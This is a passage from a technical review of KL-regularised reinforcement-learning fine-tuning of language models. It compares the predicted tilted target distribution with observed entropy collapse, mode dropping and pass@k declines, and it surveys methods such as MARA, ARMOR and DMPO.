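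Chen, Liu and colleagues developed DICE, which labels a DPO model's new samples using the model's own implicit reward, with a correction for length, and mixes in some of the original human data. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, by 8.02 points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.35 points for one based on Llama 3.

DICE's win-rate gains are weak evidence of how close the model gets to a fixed π*, because each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. As in Song and Zhu's analysis of training in rounds, two exact rounds at β would equal one round at β/2. DICE could therefore raise win rates by moving the model further from its starting point, without any new information about what people prefer.

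## Does the prediction explain why outputs become less varied?

Fine-tuned language models often give less varied responses than their reference models. If the tilted distribution has lower entropy than the reference, a model that matches it will lose variety. Some tilts raise entropy instead, as in the four-response example at β = 1. Training may also remove more variety than the tilted distribution requires, which would be evidence of a mismatch. Researchers need to estimate the tilted distribution's entropy to distinguish these explanations, because the model's entropy falls in both cases.

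### How much entropy should tilting remove?

Splitting the KL penalty into an entropy term and a likelihood term, as in the first section, gives an identity that holds for any trained model:

H(π_ref) − H(π) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_π[log π_ref(y)] − E_ref[log π_ref(y)]

Here E_ref is an average over the reference model's own responses. The entropy lost in fine-tuning equals the KL divergence from the reference model plus the increase in the average log-probability of responses under the reference model.

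With a verifiable reward, both parts are easy to estimate for the target. As β falls, the target approaches the reference distribution restricted to correct responses. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the target's KL from the reference model rises towards an upper limit of log(1/p). That limit is 1.4 nats for a prompt the reference model solves a quarter of the time, and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. To estimate the likelihood part, a researcher can sample from the reference model and compare the average log-probability of the correct responses with that of all responses.

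For example, if solutions are 500 tokens long and the reference model's entropy averages 0.3 nats per token, its total entropy is about 150 nats. If it solves the prompt a quarter of the time, and its correct responses average 20 nats higher in log-probability than its typical ones, the target loses at most about 21 nats and keeps at least about 86 per cent of the entropy. A model with almost no entropy could not be a tilt of this reference model for any β. Near-zero entropy would fit the formula only if the reference model's correct responses were already almost identical.

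Graded rewards, such as the scores of a learned reward model, usually have no such floor, because a single response has the highest score.

### When the target itself is concentrated

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, argues that correct optimisation should reduce variety, and describes the optimum as "often by construction unimodal". The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), claims more cautiously that under common settings the target's probability mass tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. Both versions derive this from the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the tilted formula.

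If two responses a and b are equally likely under the reference model, the odds of a over b under the target are exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely. Learned reward models rarely give two texts exactly the same score, so at such a small β the target puts almost all its probability on the top-scoring responses.

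*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and infers that the KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, and a response that is 10⁴³ times less likely than the best one will never be sampled in practice.

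When responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β decides which of them the target favours. In one of the preprint's simulations, one good response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the target when

β = (1 − 0.75)/(−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.13

The simulated policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Under the formula, the probabilities of the two responses are within a factor of two of each other only in a narrow range of β, from about 0.10 to 0.21. At β = 0.01, the better response is about ten billion times as likely. When there are many good responses, usually no single β gives them all similar probabilities.

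GX-Chen and colleagues also count equal rewards as a cause of collapse. Responses with the same reward keep their reference odds, so lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. In their simulation, a correct answer that started 15 times as likely as another was still 15 times as likely after training. This explains why a lopsided model stays lopsided but not why variety falls, because if the reference model spread its probability evenly over several correct answers, the target would too.

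### Changing the reward to keep variety

If the target is the problem, developers can choose another one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which edits rewards within each batch:

1. Set a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses in the batch, take the one that the reference model is most likely to give. This is the anchor, z.
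3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

The correction cancels the reference probability in the tilted formula. Every good response then has the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β), and so the same probability under the target.

In the four-response example at β = 0.25 with τ = 1, response B is the anchor. The MARA target gives B, C and D a probability of 0.33 each and A about 0.01. Its entropy is 1.14 nats, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary target, but the expected reward falls from 1.85 to 1.32 because MARA no longer treats D as better than B. The expected reward does not fall in this way when all good responses have the same reward. For long texts, though, the exact MARA target would be odd because it would make every correct solution equally likely, and far more of them are rambling than clear.

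GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat with each direction of the KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, against a learned reward model and scored the results with a different one. RLOO is a simpler relative of GRPO.

| | Untrained | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the second model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
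| Variety of word sequences | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |

Ordinary fine-tuning here made word sequences more varied and meanings less varied, while the number of distinct kinds of answer changed little relative to its standard error of about 0.25. MARA gave the highest reward and the largest number of distinct answers, but it did not restore the lost variety of meaning.

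They also applied MARA to a chemical language model, which writes molecules as text, using two reward functions that combine binding strength with ease of synthesis. With the same number of reward evaluations, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-reward molecules than the standard algorithm, REINVENT. Differences between random seeds were often as large as this gain, and the molecules were about as structurally varied as REINVENT's. The results suggest that trained models respond modestly to a change of target.

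### How training lowers entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, normally with no KL penalty. Entropy per token fell sharply at the start of every run and then kept declining to near zero. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the drop in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in test performance.

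The cause is easiest to see at a single token. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If a response with the likely token earns an above-average reward, training raises 0.9 further and entropy falls. If a response with the rare token does well, training raises 0.1 and entropy increases. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive the boundary between likely and unlikely tokens for this purpose. It is e⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy at that position, or about 0.72 in this example. Penalising a token has the opposite effect from rewarding it, which gives four cases:

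| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In an above-average response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a below-average response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In practice, the updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it, because a language model's correct responses tend to be its more probable ones. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and found that responses with a positive advantage were consistently more probable than those with a negative one. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

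Cui and colleagues express the overall effect as a covariance. For natural-gradient ascent with a learning rate of η, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π, A)

where A is the advantage. As 1/β increases, the tilted distribution's entropy changes at this same rate, so a positive covariance explains why entropy falls but isn't evidence of a mismatch. Ordinary gradient ascent replaces A with π·A in the covariance, and this extra factor does cause a departure from the tilt.

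The size of the entropy drop is better evidence of a mismatch. With verifiable rewards, the target keeps the variety among the reference model's correct responses, which is presumably well above zero for long mathematical solutions. Cui and colleagues did not measure that variety. Their default runs also had no KL penalty, so the natural comparison is with the limit of the tilts as β approaches zero, but their objective does not single out that limit.

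### Does higher reward require lower entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relation between test performance R and entropy H throughout their runs:

R = b − a·exp(H)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. exp(H) can be read as the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between, and performance rises linearly as it falls. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an average error of about 1 percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, gave the same curve.

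The tilt also implies that, for one prompt with a verifiable reward, the entropy of the whole response varies almost linearly with accuracy as β changes, and ends at the entropy of the reference model's correct responses. The fitted exponential is also nearly linear when entropy is low, so the tilt has to be identified by the curve's endpoint rather than its shape. Under the tilt, accuracy on any solvable prompt reaches 100% while some entropy is left.

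Later experiments suggest that models can gain performance without giving up entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended above that of a model trained without the bonus. In their other runs, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

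Li and colleagues controlled entropy by discarding above-average responses whenever it was too low and below-average ones whenever it was too high. Performance kept improving for up to four times as long, and a model with four billion parameters outperformed a baseline with eight billion. Hao and colleagues also questioned the covariance estimate. Across three models, its correlation with the actual change in entropy at each step was at most 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula. The close agreement that Cui and colleagues had reported was between the overall trends of the two quantities during a run.

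Cui and colleagues limited their law to runs without intervention and warned that it might not be universal. Their KL-Cov method, which penalises large changes on the tokens with the highest covariance, raised both entropy and accuracy. It applied the penalty to at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, yet kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for one with 32 billion.

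The same networks can represent distributions with higher entropy and better accuracy than those plain GRPO produces. The fitted curve therefore describes a particular way of training, and misspecification is unlikely to explain the collapse in entropy.

### Equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests whether equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds, although they present it as support for their account of collapse. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They varied β from 0.001 to 0.03 and used several random seeds.

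All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number. Most settled on 1, the more likely answer under the base model, so the others must have settled on 2. The tilted distribution can't produce both results, because every run had the same reference model and rewards, and therefore the same target odds of 1 against 2. The formula keeps the base model's odds, which favor 1, so a run that always answers 2 has reversed them. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the objective would not make a lopsided model even, but in these runs training made the model more lopsided than the target distribution. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often.

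Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse gradient ascent on expected reward alone, for a model that has one adjustable score per outcome. The odds of any two outcomes then change at the rate

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j

Two equally good outcomes have equal advantages, but the more probable one gets the larger update. This makes it more probable still, so its updates keep growing. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the model ends up producing only one outcome, even with perfect exploration.

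Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The tilt keeps the odds between the correct answers at 1.5 to 1. But solving the equation numerically gives odds of about 4.8 to 1 when the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1 per cent, and about 13 to 1 when it reaches 0.1 per cent. This distortion is large, though it grows more slowly than the exponential rate that Sinha and colleagues describe. The advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining error rate, so the updates shrink as the model improves. If every outcome had the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

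Natural-gradient ascent removes the factor p_i, so it follows the tilts exactly and keeps the odds of equally good answers fixed. Expected reward does not depend on how probability is split between the two correct answers. The distortion therefore comes from how ordinary gradient ascent moves through the space of distributions.

Sinha and colleagues also say their equation holds with KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective. Once one correct answer has gained too much, the penalty pushes it back towards its reference odds. This correction is proportional to β, so with β = 0.001 a run can end long before the odds recover. That would account for the runs that always answered 1. The runs that always answered 2 probably also needed luck in early sampling, because the equation favours whichever answer starts ahead.

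The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which GRPO can estimate from how often the outcome appears in a group. Training then settles where probability is proportional to reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The corrected model's distance from the reward-proportional target was about a tenth of GRPO's. The grid experiment is weaker evidence about the tilt than the experiment with 1 and 2, because GRPO had an entropy bonus here. If that bonus applies to sequences of moves, the exact optimum also favours regions that can be reached by more routes.

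### What happens when researchers vary the penalty?

With a verifiable reward, the target barely depends on β over the range that developers normally use, although in general raising β should bring the target closer to the reference model and so preserve more of its variety. If the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time, the target is right 99.96 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.001 can raise this by at most 0.04 percentage points, and the relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same. A large effect of β within this range therefore suggests that training has not reached the target.

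Cui and colleagues tested several weights for a penalty on departing from the reference model. The penalty stabilized entropy but gave lower test accuracy than training without it. If their weights were in the usual range, the formula predicts almost no loss of accuracy on the training prompts, but it makes no prediction for test prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept entropy high by slowing the model's departure from its starting point, much like the early stopping that Gao and colleagues observed. When Cui and colleagues used an entropy bonus, coefficients of 0.001 or less had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving on the other methods.

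Settings that do not appear in the formula also had large effects. When Jin and colleagues raised GRPO's upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 per cent, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. The limit acts mainly on rare tokens, because a token with a probability above 0.83 can't rise by 20 per cent. Standard clipping therefore blocks many of the updates that would raise entropy. Allowing larger decreases made the collapse worse.

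If the objective includes a KL penalty, all these runs have the same target, and at most one can have reached it. If it doesn't, many distributions are optimal, and the clipping limits help determine which one training approaches. In both cases, the tilted formula alone can't predict the final entropy.

The choice of training prompts also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell further when they trained on fewer or more similar problems. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained models without a KL penalty on 13 or more differently worded instructions instead of one. Entropy changed more smoothly, and performance collapsed much later. Under the formula, a prompt's target doesn't depend on the other prompts in the training set, so these effects must come from the weights that prompts share or from training that stops before the optimum.

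### Losses without a known target

For models trained on learned rewards, the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. GX-Chen and colleagues did not compute the target's variety on any of their measures, so this fall could be equal to, larger than, or smaller than what the tilt requires. The target's variety depends on β and on how the reward model's scores vary among responses to the same prompt, so showing that a small β can produce collapse doesn't show that the target explains a particular loss.

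If a sampler such as QAlign converged at the training β, researchers could use the same measures to compare the variety of its samples with that of the trained model's responses. If the measurements agreed, the loss of variety would come from the target distribution.

The tilted distribution does not predict whether outputs will become less varied on prompts outside the training set, even if the model matches it exactly on the training prompts. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but entropy also fell, by a smaller amount, on prompts from other domains. The objective contains neither a reward nor a KL penalty for those prompts, so it defines no target for them. The loss of variety there depends on how the network generalises.

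## Do trained models drop good answers that the predicted distribution keeps?

A model can lose much of its variety and still occasionally give every good answer. The tilted distribution doesn't drop any good answers, since with a verifiable reward it makes every correct response more likely. Many researchers think trained models do drop some, and they blame the direction of the KL divergence in the objective.

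### Mode-seeking

A mode of a distribution is a region of high probability, such as one way of proving a theorem. Suppose the target gives half its probability to each of two proofs. A model that always writes the first proof has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and an infinite forward KL. More generally, if a model drops responses that hold a fraction d of the target's probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, its reverse KL is −log(1−d). This lowers the training objective by only β times that amount. At β = 0.001, dropping half the target's probability lowers the objective by 0.0007 units of reward.

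Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. They usually illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimising the forward KL stretches it over both, including the gap between them.

A single bell curve can't match two peaks, and the illustration depends on that. A network that can match its target has the same optimum under either divergence, so neither drops a mode there. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan work this out for a model with one component for old behaviour and one for new. Let w be the model's weight on the old component and a the target's. If the components don't overlap and each is already correct, the reverse KL is

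w·log(w/a) + (1−w)·log((1−w)/(1−a))

This is lowest at w = a, so the model keeps the old behaviour. In the same setting, minimising a forward KL on new data alone drives w to zero. The new data contain no old behaviour, so a model with w = 0 matches them perfectly, which makes the result weaker evidence against forward KL than it seems.

They also point out that reverse KL can fail in practice when the old component has little weight, because most batches of samples then contain none of it. If the weight is 1 per cent, a batch of eight samples contains none of it 92 per cent of the time. The label "mode-seeking" therefore matters when the network can't represent the target or when training stops at a distribution other than the target.

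### Correct answers only

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines both situations when the reward is either 1 or 0. Without a KL penalty, a model that repeats one correct proof scores the same as a model that produces all the correct proofs.

A small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference distribution restricted to correct responses, which is the tilted distribution's limit as β goes to zero. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. If the reference model is right with probability p, any always-correct distribution q satisfies

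KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered) + log(1/p)

The filtered model is therefore the always-correct distribution closest to the reference model. The identity also shows that the objective is β·KL(q‖filtered) higher for the filtered model than for any other always-correct distribution q. This gap is positive whenever β is positive, but it shrinks toward zero as β does.

Developers can't avoid the problem by minimising the reverse KL to the filtered model directly. This divergence is always infinite, because a language model gives some probability to every text, including wrong answers. The forward KL from the filtered model is finite.

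The tilted distribution succeeds 90 per cent of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference model is right a tenth of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the success rate and deriving β from it, because the same β gives very different success rates for different reference models.

His five-output example shows what happens when neither the tilted distribution nor the filtered model is available. The first three outputs are correct.

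| | Reference | Filtered | Faithful | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.05 |
| Output 2 (correct) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.409 | 0.05 |
| Output 3 (correct) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.335 | 0.88 |
| Output 4 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| Output 5 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.22 |

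The faithful candidate keeps the reference odds among correct outputs but is wrong 7 per cent of the time. The skewed candidate is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but almost always gives output 3. You would have to move 7 per cent of the filtered distribution's probability to get the faithful candidate, and 54 per cent to get the skewed one. But the skewed candidate has the higher objective whenever β is below about 0.064, because its extra 5 points of accuracy then outweigh β times its extra 0.78 nats of KL. At those values of β, a network that could represent only these two distributions should end up at the skewed one, even with perfect optimisation.

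### A network that sees one token back

Dymetman then trained a language model small enough to compute everything exactly. Each text consists of three tokens, each with three possible values, so there are 27 possible texts. A text is correct if its first and last tokens are the same. The reference model produces a correct text about 35 per cent of the time. The trained network is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. It can't use the first token when choosing the last, so it can't represent the filtered model.

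He ran gradient ascent on the exact objective for a range of β:

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 texts |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives roughly half its probability to the six correct texts other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the trained network has a forward KL of about 6.3 nats from the filtered model, compared with 1.0 for the bigram network that minimizes it. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and found the same pattern.

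He concludes that misspecification combined with a small β causes the collapse. This explains why the network favours 000, 111 and 222, since a bigram model can produce all three by copying the previous token. Low coverage also partly reflects a trade-off with accuracy, because the bigram network with the lowest forward KL is right only 39 per cent of the time.

Misspecification doesn't explain the last step, from three texts to one, because the network could represent a better policy than the one gradient ascent found. A bigram network can give the first token any distribution and then copy that token, so it can produce only the three correct texts, in their reference odds. This policy is closer to the reference model than one that only writes 000, so it has a higher objective at every β.

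Dymetman reports a similar failure in a network that takes both earlier tokens as input and so can represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the network still collapsed because the steep gain in accuracy early in training pushed it towards a single output. Starting training from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so poor optimisation accounts for a good part of the lost answers even when there are only 27 possible texts.

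### What the formula predicts for repeated attempts

Real models produce far too many texts to list, but repeated sampling gives a sharp test. The measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct response in k tries. If a model is right with probability s on a prompt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so it has a higher success rate on every prompt that the reference model sometimes but not always solves. For every k and every positive β, its pass@k is at least as high as the reference model's on each prompt, and therefore on average.

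If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, its pass@256 is about 2.5 per cent. At β = 0.1, an ordinary value, the tilted distribution would have a 69 per cent chance of solving it in one try.

A model can lose nearly all its variety and still pass this test, since always writing the same correct proof gives a pass@k of 100 per cent. A fall in pass@k on training prompts is therefore worse than mode collapse among correct answers, because it means the model has moved probability from correct answers to wrong ones on some prompts. That isn't optimal for expected reward, with or without a KL penalty.

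The test covers only prompts from training, since a fall on held-out prompts could come from poor generalisation.

### Where pass@k falls

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models nearly always did better on one try, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries per problem. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters beat its trained version by about 9 points with 128 tries per problem. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 tries each, a seven-billion-parameter starting model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

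These results come from held-out problems, but one of the experiments also includes training problems. In that experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and 821 similar ones were kept for testing.

| Training steps | Trained problems, pass@1 | Trained problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
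| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on trained problems, a net loss of 58 problems, although the formula predicts no fall. It fell by 5.2 points on held-out problems. Generalisation therefore seems to account for only part of the fall that researchers usually report. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on trained problems fell for five and rose by half a point for the sixth, Reinforce++. These changes were all under 2 points, so some could be noise.

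The runs had no KL penalty, so more than one model could maximise expected reward. Any such model would solve every solvable training problem on the first try. The starting model solved 67.2 per cent of the training problems within 256 tries, so an optimal model's pass@1 would be at least 67.2 per cent. After 450 steps, pass@1 was 42.5 per cent and still rising, so training had not reached an optimum.

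Unfinished training alone would not explain the fall in pass@256, because every partial tilt also has a higher pass@k than the reference model. This is guaranteed only for ordinary sampling, however, and Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a lower temperature, a partial tilt could have a lower pass@k than the reference model, but the final optimum could not, because every response it can produce is correct.

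Lucky guesses don't explain the mismatch with the prediction either. With hundreds of tries, a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and a more random starting model might do so more often. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of those problems. The training reward also depends only on the final answer, so under the formula, lucky guesses should become more likely too.

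The details of GRPO suggest how a model could stop solving a problem that it once solved. With 128 problems per step, each problem came up about 29 times in 450 steps, with eight responses each time. If the starting model solves a problem once in 256 tries and this rate stays the same, there is a 41 per cent chance that it gives no correct response to that problem in all 450 steps. A group with no correct response has advantages of zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. But its success rate still changes, because updates for other problems change the same weights.

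Yue and colleagues tested two possible explanations. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, but pass@k improved only slightly, so low entropy isn't the whole cause. They also added a KL term with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula doesn't explain that drop, because at such a small β the target is almost exactly the filtered model.

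They infer that current training makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't teach fundamentally new ones, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title, which adds "Beyond the Base Model". The tilted distribution is compatible with parts of both views. It can't create a response that has zero probability under the reference model, but at β = 0.05 it raises a success rate of one in a million to 99.8 per cent, which would look like a new ability in any practical test. A rise in pass@k above the base model is therefore consistent with the formula, but the falls need explaining.

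### Does a stronger penalty preserve the reference model's answers?

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied what a KL penalty preserves. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using DAPO with no KL penalty, and saved the checkpoint just before its score on the 2024 AIME began to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint with a KL penalty, using this already trained model as the reference. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

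KL penalties with β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall in AIME scores, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped improvement. Measured after 100 steps, KL(π‖π_ref) shrank drastically as β increased, but KL(π_ref‖π) fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. The researchers conclude that reverse KL lets the model abandon many of the reference model's responses.

KL(π_ref‖π) grows when training suppresses wrong answers as well as when it drops good ones, so a large value doesn't by itself show that the model dropped good answers. How the two KL divergences change with β is more informative. If the reference model is right half the time, raising β from 0.01 to 1 would lower the exact tilt's KL(π_ref‖π) from about 49 nats to 0.12, but its KL(π‖π_ref) only from 0.69 to 0.11. The first should therefore shrink far more than the second, but Huang and colleagues found the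 reverse. Their runs evidently did not follow the tilts as β changed, though 100 steps may have been too few to approach any optimum.

The mode-seeking explanation also doesn't fit well with their estimator. For their main results they used k3 in the loss, and the analysis of GRPO showed that its average gradient lowers a forward KL from the reference model. But when applied token by token, it does this only after openings that the trained model writes. Once the model stops beginning solutions in a certain way, neither the penalty nor the reward brings that beginning back. Sampling from the current model could therefore cause it to drop good answers even when the penalty is mass-covering.

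ARMOR supplies the missing samples by adding one correct response from the reference model to each problem's group. This alone stabilised training. The full method also optimises a mixture of the current and reference models and periodically resets the reference. It raised average accuracy on three competition benchmarks from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 45.6 to 54.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base. Average pass@16 rose from 60.5 to 62.3 per cent and from 70.6 to 72.2 per cent, respectively. The networks stayed the same size, so they evidently had enough capacity to gain accuracy without losing coverage.

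### Training for coverage

If the direction of the KL divergence causes the loss, training towards the same target with another divergence should prevent it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, come closest to testing this. They take the filtered model as an explicit target and give each sampled response the score

(filtered(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10. A wrong answer always scores −1. When α is close to 1, every correct answer scores about 0, so the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning. When α is 0, a correct answer that the model gives half as often as the target scores 1, and one that it gives a tenth as often scores 9. Changing α from 0 to 1 moves the method from forward KL to reverse KL.

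They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They used about 10,000 problems for training, and the results below are for 200 held-out problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
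| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Given 256 tries at each problem, GRPO without a penalty solved a net 11 fewer problems than the reference model. The entropy of the lemmas its proofs used fell from 4.1 to 2.6 nats. On one problem Kruszewski and colleagues examined, it wrote the same proof 16 times. Low values of α preserved coverage but improved accuracy much less.

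Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that diversity disappears because of the divergence used to approximate it with a restricted network. Their results show that the choice of divergence matters, but not that the network is too restricted to reach the target. The target is the same for every α, and a model that had reached it would solve each solvable training problem on the first try. Nothing in the table suggests that any run came close to this. Training lasted only 200 steps, so the runs could differ simply because each α led them along a different path. The cap on the score also means that α = 0 doesn't exactly minimise the forward KL.

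Similarly, the target for the GRPO run with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000 on every training problem, but accuracy on the held-out problems rose by only 5 points. The penalty probably kept coverage high by making the model change more slowly during training.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty instead. Their method, DPH-RL, replaces the reverse KL from the initial model with a mass-covering divergence, such as the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and estimates it on samples drawn from the initial model. They report better pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries, and less forgetting on other tasks. These gains are weaker evidence about whether ordinary training misses the tilted distribution, because a different penalty has a different optimum. They do support the idea that including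 the initial model's own answers in training protects those answers, as the added samples in ARMOR do.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a second loss to GRPO and call the method DMPO. Each response in a sampled group gets a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature. The loss penalises the squared difference between that target and the model's own share. *Beyond Mode Collapse* tests DMPO on combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. DMPO scored 43.9 per cent on solution quality and GRPO scored 40.1 per cent. On versions with images, the scores were 43.1 and 38.4 per cent. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 2 points.

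The DMPO paper presents its method as an approximation to forward KL and attributes collapse to reverse KL. It argues in part that without an entropy bonus the target is a single highest-reward response, but this is wrong for 0/1 rewards, where all correct responses tie. DMPO's target also leaves out the reference model's probabilities. It spreads probability only over responses that the current model has just sampled, so DMPO can slow the loss of rare answers but can't restore an answer that the model no longer gives.

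*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a separate method with the same initials that does train toward the tilted distribution itself. It minimises a forward KL by reweighting samples, and it trains models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens.

### Are large networks flexible enough?

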